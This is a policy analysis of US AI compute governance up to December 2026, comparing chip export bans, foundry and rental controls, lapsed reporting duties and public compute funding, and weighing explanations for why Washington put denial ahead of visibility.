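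Nvidia moved first, announcing on November 30 that specialized cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. Nvidia can impose this condition on its direct customers much faster than BIS can write a rule, and can change it whenever it likes. A customer that refuses the software has broken a contract with Nvidia rather than American export law.

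## Which functions were built and why restriction came first

As of December 2026, most of the rules restricting certain buyers' access to compute were still in force, but the federal rules that would have let US officials see who was training AI in the country were not. The table compares the main measures. A measure's function on paper is what it would do if officials fully implemented it, and its function in practice is what they have used it for so far.

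| Measure | Function on paper | Function in practice | Stage reached | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip bans, 2022 and 2023 | Denial | Denial, with some visibility | Operated | In force, with exceptions |
| Equipment and memory controls | Denial | Denial | Operated | In force |
| Foundry rule, 2025 | Denial and visibility | Denial, with reports on some designers | Operated | In force, tightened in November 2026 |
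| Diffusion framework, 2025 | Denial by quota, with visibility | Almost none | Adopted | Lapsed |
| Chip sales decided case by case | Denial, relaxed for chosen buyers | The same | Operated | In force |
| Rental limit and country licenses, 2026 | Denial and visibility | Too early to tell | Adopted | In force |
| Public computers | Supply | Supply, on a small scale | Operated | Running, with expansions planned |
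| US reporting duties, 2023 | Visibility | Visibility, once | Survey operated; rule only proposed | Lapsed |
| EU and state reporting laws | Visibility, backed by fines | Too little public record to tell | Adopted | In force, except New York's |
| Cloud identity checks, 2024 | Visibility | None | Proposed | Not finalized |
| BIS inspections and penalties | Enforcement | Enforcement, growing since 2025 | Operated | In use |
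| Chip Security Act | Visibility and enforcement | None | Proposed | Awaiting final votes |

Compute policy leaned toward enforcement if the term includes every restriction, since restrictions make up more than half of the entries in the table. For most of the period, though, it did not lean toward catching and punishing people who broke the rules. In 2025 BIS still had only 12 officers abroad. Singapore brought the earliest charges in the main chip-smuggling cases in February 2025, 28 months after the first ban.

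Allocation dominated, mostly in the form of denial. BIS's rules apply to nearly every advanced chip made outside China, while Britain's two public machines hold about 0.04 percent of the world's AI compute. Both count as allocation, but using the same term for them can hide how little compute governments gave to people who lacked it.

The pattern is also largely American, since the EU and California have reporting laws in force that preserve some visibility. The question is why the US federal government, which has authority over the companies that own most AI chips, put denial first and let its reporting duties lapse.

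### What officials said they wanted

American officials were open about aiming the bans at China. In September 2022, three weeks before the first ban, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the US needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. In 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security said the controls restricted China's access to chips "critical for military advantage". The aims then widened. Squire Patton Boggs describes the December 2024 rules as an attempt to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau wrote that it wanted to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips.

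These statements aren't conclusive. Export law authorizes controls for reasons of national security and foreign policy, so BIS would have cited security even if officials had mainly wanted to help American AI companies. But researchers outside government saw similar motives. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that governments were targeting compute mostly for geopolitical reasons, to help their own countries thrive and to stop adversaries from misusing AI.

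Officials gave different reasons for the reporting duties. The White House wanted to know that models were safe before release, while BIS, acting under a defense law, cited the military's need for reliable suppliers. Comparing pairs of measures shows more about the government's priorities than these statements do.

### Export law, the Defense Production Act and emergency powers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote its bans under the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts it from the usual duty to seek public comment before a rule takes effect. *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) and the foundry rule of January 2025 were both interim final rules issued under this exemption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule took effect on November 19, two months before the comment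 period ends. BIS can also impose a license requirement by writing to a single company, as it did with Nvidia's H20, and WilmerHale reports that the November rule gives it another power of this type.

The two main visibility measures depended on different laws. The reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, and the cloud identity checks relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate many foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency.

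| | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Defense Production Act (1950) | International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power most relevant to compute | Requiring licenses for exports | Demanding information from industry | Regulating dealings with foreigners |
| Comments before a rule takes effect | Not required | Normally at least 30 days | Not usually required, but the 2021 order on cloud customers called for them |
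| How long the power lasts | Permanent | Congress has to renew most of it periodically | As long as the president renews the emergency each year |
| Longest prison term | 20 years | 1 year, for refusing to answer | 20 years |
| Compute measures | Chip, equipment, foundry and rental controls | 2024 survey and proposed quarterly reports | Cloud identity checks |

The October 2022 chip ban and the proposed quarterly reports show how much the choice of law affected the speed of regulation. The chip ban took effect two weeks after BIS released the rule. BIS took more than ten months after Biden's order to propose the quarterly reports. It then asked for comments and had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order about four months after the proposal. If BIS had issued an interim final rule on reporting in early 2024, the new administration would at least have had to decide what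 to do with a regulation already in force.

But two other cases show that a strong legal basis wasn't enough. The diffusion framework was a binding rule under export law, and BIS used a press release to announce that it would stop enforcing it. The identity checks were based on Trump's own order from January 2021, which he never revoked, and almost six years later the Commerce Department still hasn't finished them. The law can explain why bans arrived quickly, but not why one administration dropped a binding rule and two administrations left an order half carried out.

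The Defense Production Act also shows that the law did not force the government to choose denial. Sastry and colleagues point out that the act lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders for standard products first. A president could have tried to use this power to obtain chips for a public computer during a shortage, but none of the American programs relied on it.

### A rival abroad or risks at home

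If officials mainly cared about China, we would expect them to have built visibility where it helped them track China and neglected it elsewhere. Two reporting duties fit this prediction well. The duty on owners of large clusters in the United States lapsed in January 2025, while the monthly reports that BIS introduced in November 2026 cover chips sent to places from which they might reach China.

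The two duties also rested on different laws, so the comparison doesn't isolate the motive. The history of customer checks helps because the checks were also meant for a foreign target that officials cared about less, hackers who rented American servers. The 2021 order was aimed at those hackers, but the checks it called for did not take effect. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers had meanwhile proposed customer checks to close a gap in the October 2022 export controls. In 2026, when BIS wanted to keep Chinese companies from renting advanced chips, it included customer checks in an interim final rule and put them into effect immediately.

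This is the best-supported explanation, but it doesn't mean the government was indifferent to dangerous AI at home. Biden's officials tried to collect information about it, and Trump's introduced voluntary testing of new models in 2026. Both administrations put less legal force behind these efforts than behind the controls on China.

### A ban is cheap for the government

Denying chips requires little public money because a few companies control the supply. BIS can write a rule and leave Nvidia, TSMC and a handful of server makers to check their orders. BIS's entire budget for fiscal 2024 was $191 million. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 chips it could no longer sell, which was more than 20 times BIS's budget, and none of it appeared in the federal budget.

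The concentrated supply chain would also have made visibility easy to achieve. Sastry and colleagues describe an international chip registry in which producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of an AI chip and auditors check the ledger. The foundry rule used the supply chain both to deny chips and to collect reports, but BIS exempted the largest chip designers from reporting. Nvidia and Google know how many chips they make, so reporting the totals would have taken them little effort. Concentration therefore helps explain why BIS preferred denying chips to buying them for researchers, but not why it preferred denial to visibility.

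Concentration may better explain why enforcement in the strict sense fell behind. A rule can cover most chips when they leave the factory, but afterward they pass through server makers, brokers and data centers in dozens of countries. BIS could expand the list of forbidden sales by itself, but it needed money from Congress to hire the staff to look for violations. Congress gave BIS's enforcement unit a funding increase for fiscal 2026, three years after the first chip ban.

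### Did companies lobby reporting away?

Lobbying does not explain well why the chip bans outlasted the proposed quarterly reports. Developers complained about the reports, and they had lobbyists while Chinese buyers did not. But American chipmakers had much more to lose from the bans than developers did from reporting, which BIS estimated would take each developer about 330 hours a year. If lobbying decided which policies lasted, Nvidia should have got rid of the bans long before developers got rid of the reports.

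Nvidia tried to limit the bans, with mixed results. Eastland reports that Senator Jim Banks accused the company of spending $5 million and hiring dozens of lobbyists to fight his GAIN AI Act, which Congress dropped in 2025. Banks's new bill, the AI Overwatch Act, goes further and would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. In December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill.

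Public attention had shifted considerably that year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new push for controls. Industry seems to have kept some influence over details. The Match Act, a third bill in the package besides the Chip Security Act, would have barred companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but according to Eastland, lawmakers changed it to let them ask the US government for permission.

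Industry was also divided over the bans. Chipmakers lost customers, but American AI developers benefited because their Chinese competitors got fewer chips. Anthropic, for example, supported the diffusion framework. No company gained a comparable commercial advantage from having to report its own training runs, which helps explain why business support for reporting was weak. It is harder to show that lobbying stopped it.

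Some opponents objected to reporting duties on the merits. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a threshold set at today's frontier will soon cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He adds that many thresholds missed "reasoning" models, whose abilities came largely from extra training after the initial stage. Ball would regulate the companies at the frontier rather than individual models. His list of useful safeguards still includes telling officials how people use models and submitting models for security tests before release. His criticism is therefore a reason to change what triggers a report, which the government could have done without giving up reports.

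### Money and goodwill

Supplying compute requires annual funding, and the United States provided little. The operations center of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gets $7 million a year, whereas the task force that designed the program recommended about $433 million a year. A chip ban does not need such funding, so it could continue while NAIRR still needed money from Congress.

But cost can't be the whole explanation, because Congress also approved about $39 billion in manufacturing incentives for chip factories, 15 times what the task force wanted for researchers. Lawmakers were willing to spend heavily on chips when they expected domestic production and jobs in return. Britain, the EU and India also funded public or subsidized compute. The low priority of university researchers explains the American choice better than a general shortage of funds does.

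The diffusion framework damaged goodwill with U.S. partners. It set quotas for 17 EU members, Switzerland and Israel, while the license requirements that BIS had extended to some 40 countries in 2023 spared close partners and caused much less diplomatic trouble. Morrison Foerster says BIS dropped the framework "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies", but it is unclear from this which protests mattered more. Nvidia and foreign governments objected at the same time, and the new administration also wanted to negotiate chip sales itself.

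Washington was still willing to offend some partners afterward. The November 2026 rule imposed license requirements on Malaysia and four other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened to lower the export-control status of countries that tolerate evasion. But Washington cited the risk of diversion for all five countries. Malaysia can dispute that reason but at least knows what it is, whereas Poland never learned why it ranked below Germany.

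### Support under two presidents

The bans outlasted the administration that wrote them, whereas the reporting duties Biden imposed ended on Trump's first day in office. Members of both parties in Congress supported chip controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backs all three bills in the defense package, including the one by Banks, a Republican. When Trump met China's leader in September 2026, senior Senate Democrats pressed him on chip controls, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

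The White House was less consistent. Trump allowed H20 and then H200 sales to China and gave favored Emirati companies license-free access. But he kept the system of controls while making these exceptions, a different choice from the one he made about reporting. The most powerful chips stayed off limits to China, and Eastland reports that Trump has repeatedly supported that restriction.

Bipartisan support explains little by itself, because it leaves open why both parties supported the bans but not the reporting duties. The most likely reason is competition with China, which brings the explanation back to the aim of the bans. Support for the reporting duties was narrower from the start. Republicans objected to the use of the Defense Production Act, and Biden had put the duties in an order that covered many disputed subjects, such as discrimination, so revoking the order also ended the duties.

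This may change soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and Nvidia's chip sales. A subpoena could get some of the information a reporting rule would have collected, but only about companies and incidents lawmakers already suspect.

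### How each ban led to the next

The first ban created reasons for others. Nvidia designed the A800 around the 2022 thresholds, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote them. Chinese companies bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, so BIS extended the controls to more countries. Huawei obtained chips that TSMC had made for another customer, so BIS regulated foundries. Chinese companies began renting chips in nearby countries, as the National Law Review describes, so BIS limited rentals. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the administration's new name for AI, states that the rental rule is meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions.

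This order reflects path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions make some later ones easier or more attractive. BIS already had the staff, the law and a tested unit of measurement, total processing performance (TPP), which it used to define restricted chips, then to set the diffusion quotas, and then to limit rentals. Officials could add another restriction by inserting a few paragraphs into existing regulations, while anyone who wanted domestic reporting had to start again after January 2025.

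When a ban fails, outsiders can also find evidence of the failure. Journalists can photograph restricted chips on sale in Shenzhen, and a laboratory can open a Huawei processor and find a die made by TSMC. Each discovery embarrasses the government and gives lawmakers a specific gap to close. When the government doesn't collect reports on training runs, no similar evidence appears, because nobody outside the company knows what officials missed. This difference probably helped the bans expand, though that is hard to test.

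The November 2026 rule is the best evidence for path dependence, because it added broad controls under an administration that had spent eighteen months loosening chip controls. The administration had called the diffusion framework too burdensome, yet WilmerHale notes that the rule's limit on rentals, 12 million TPP, is less than half of what the framework would have let a company import without a license. However, the framework's limit applied to a buyer's yearly imports, while the rule's limit applies to computing power for Chinese customers.

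Politics may be another reason for the timing. BIS released the rule twelve days after the midterm elections and three days after Huang resigned (he returned eleven days later). Morrison Foerster mentions both the attention to chip diversion and the expected scrutiny from Congress. But the rule is 132 pages long, and officials are unlikely to have drafted all of it in twelve days, so politics may have determined its release date more than its contents.

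Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule kept two provisions of the diffusion framework: a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the rule that brings foreign-made advanced chips under American jurisdiction. No comparable provision survived from the proposed quarterly reports.

A former congressman argues for breaking this habit in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China's rocket program. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. The restriction's own supporters came to regret it, but it lasted about fifteen years. Congress did not let the president loosen the controls until the defense act for fiscal 2013, and the change took effect in 2014.

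He thinks chip controls are having the same effect, and cites Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Export controls can't account for all of that growth, because Beijing was also turning away American chips that Washington had agreed to sell. The satellite case is better evidence that controls are hard to remove than that chip controls will fail.

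Path dependence also has limits as an explanation, since BIS eased the controls on the H20 and the H200, and it abandoned the framework's quotas within four months. Concern about China and a convenient export law explain the first ban better than path dependence, which can't explain it. After that, path dependence helps explain why officials kept extending bans instead of starting on something else.

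### Visibility inside the bans

Another reading is that the government never neglected visibility but built it into the bans. A good deal of evidence supports this, since BIS has added several visibility measures that it did not have in 2022. It introduced advance notices and customs labels for some chips in 2023, foundry reports in 2025, lists of remote users for H200 sales in January 2026 and monthly shipment reports that November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers now have to keep records of foreign data centers' customer checks.

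The growth was uneven, however. Holland & Knight notes that the November rule abolished the authorization for data center operators that BIS had vetted in advance. BIS gained shipment reports for five countries but gave up a way to get much fuller reports on some of the world's largest owners of compute, including on their chips in the United States.

The information that BIS does get is also narrow. It helps officials find out whether a chip or its computing power is going to a forbidden user, so it stops being useful once they are satisfied that the user is allowed. Officials learn almost nothing from it about what allowed users are training, how capable their models are or how well they protect those models, all of which the lapsed reports covered.

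Even a revived reporting duty would have been hard to verify, as the bans are. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) observed that neither Biden's order nor the EU's AI Act provided practical ways to check whether companies were telling the truth, such as random inspections. It suggested that cloud companies could help, because basic technical data probably show whether a customer is training a large model. It also recommended extending the planned checks on foreign customers to American companies training at the frontier. The November 2026 rule is instead designed only to identify customers with ties to China and other embargoed countries. An American developer could therefore rent 100,000 H100s in Norway without anyone having to tell BIS what it was training.
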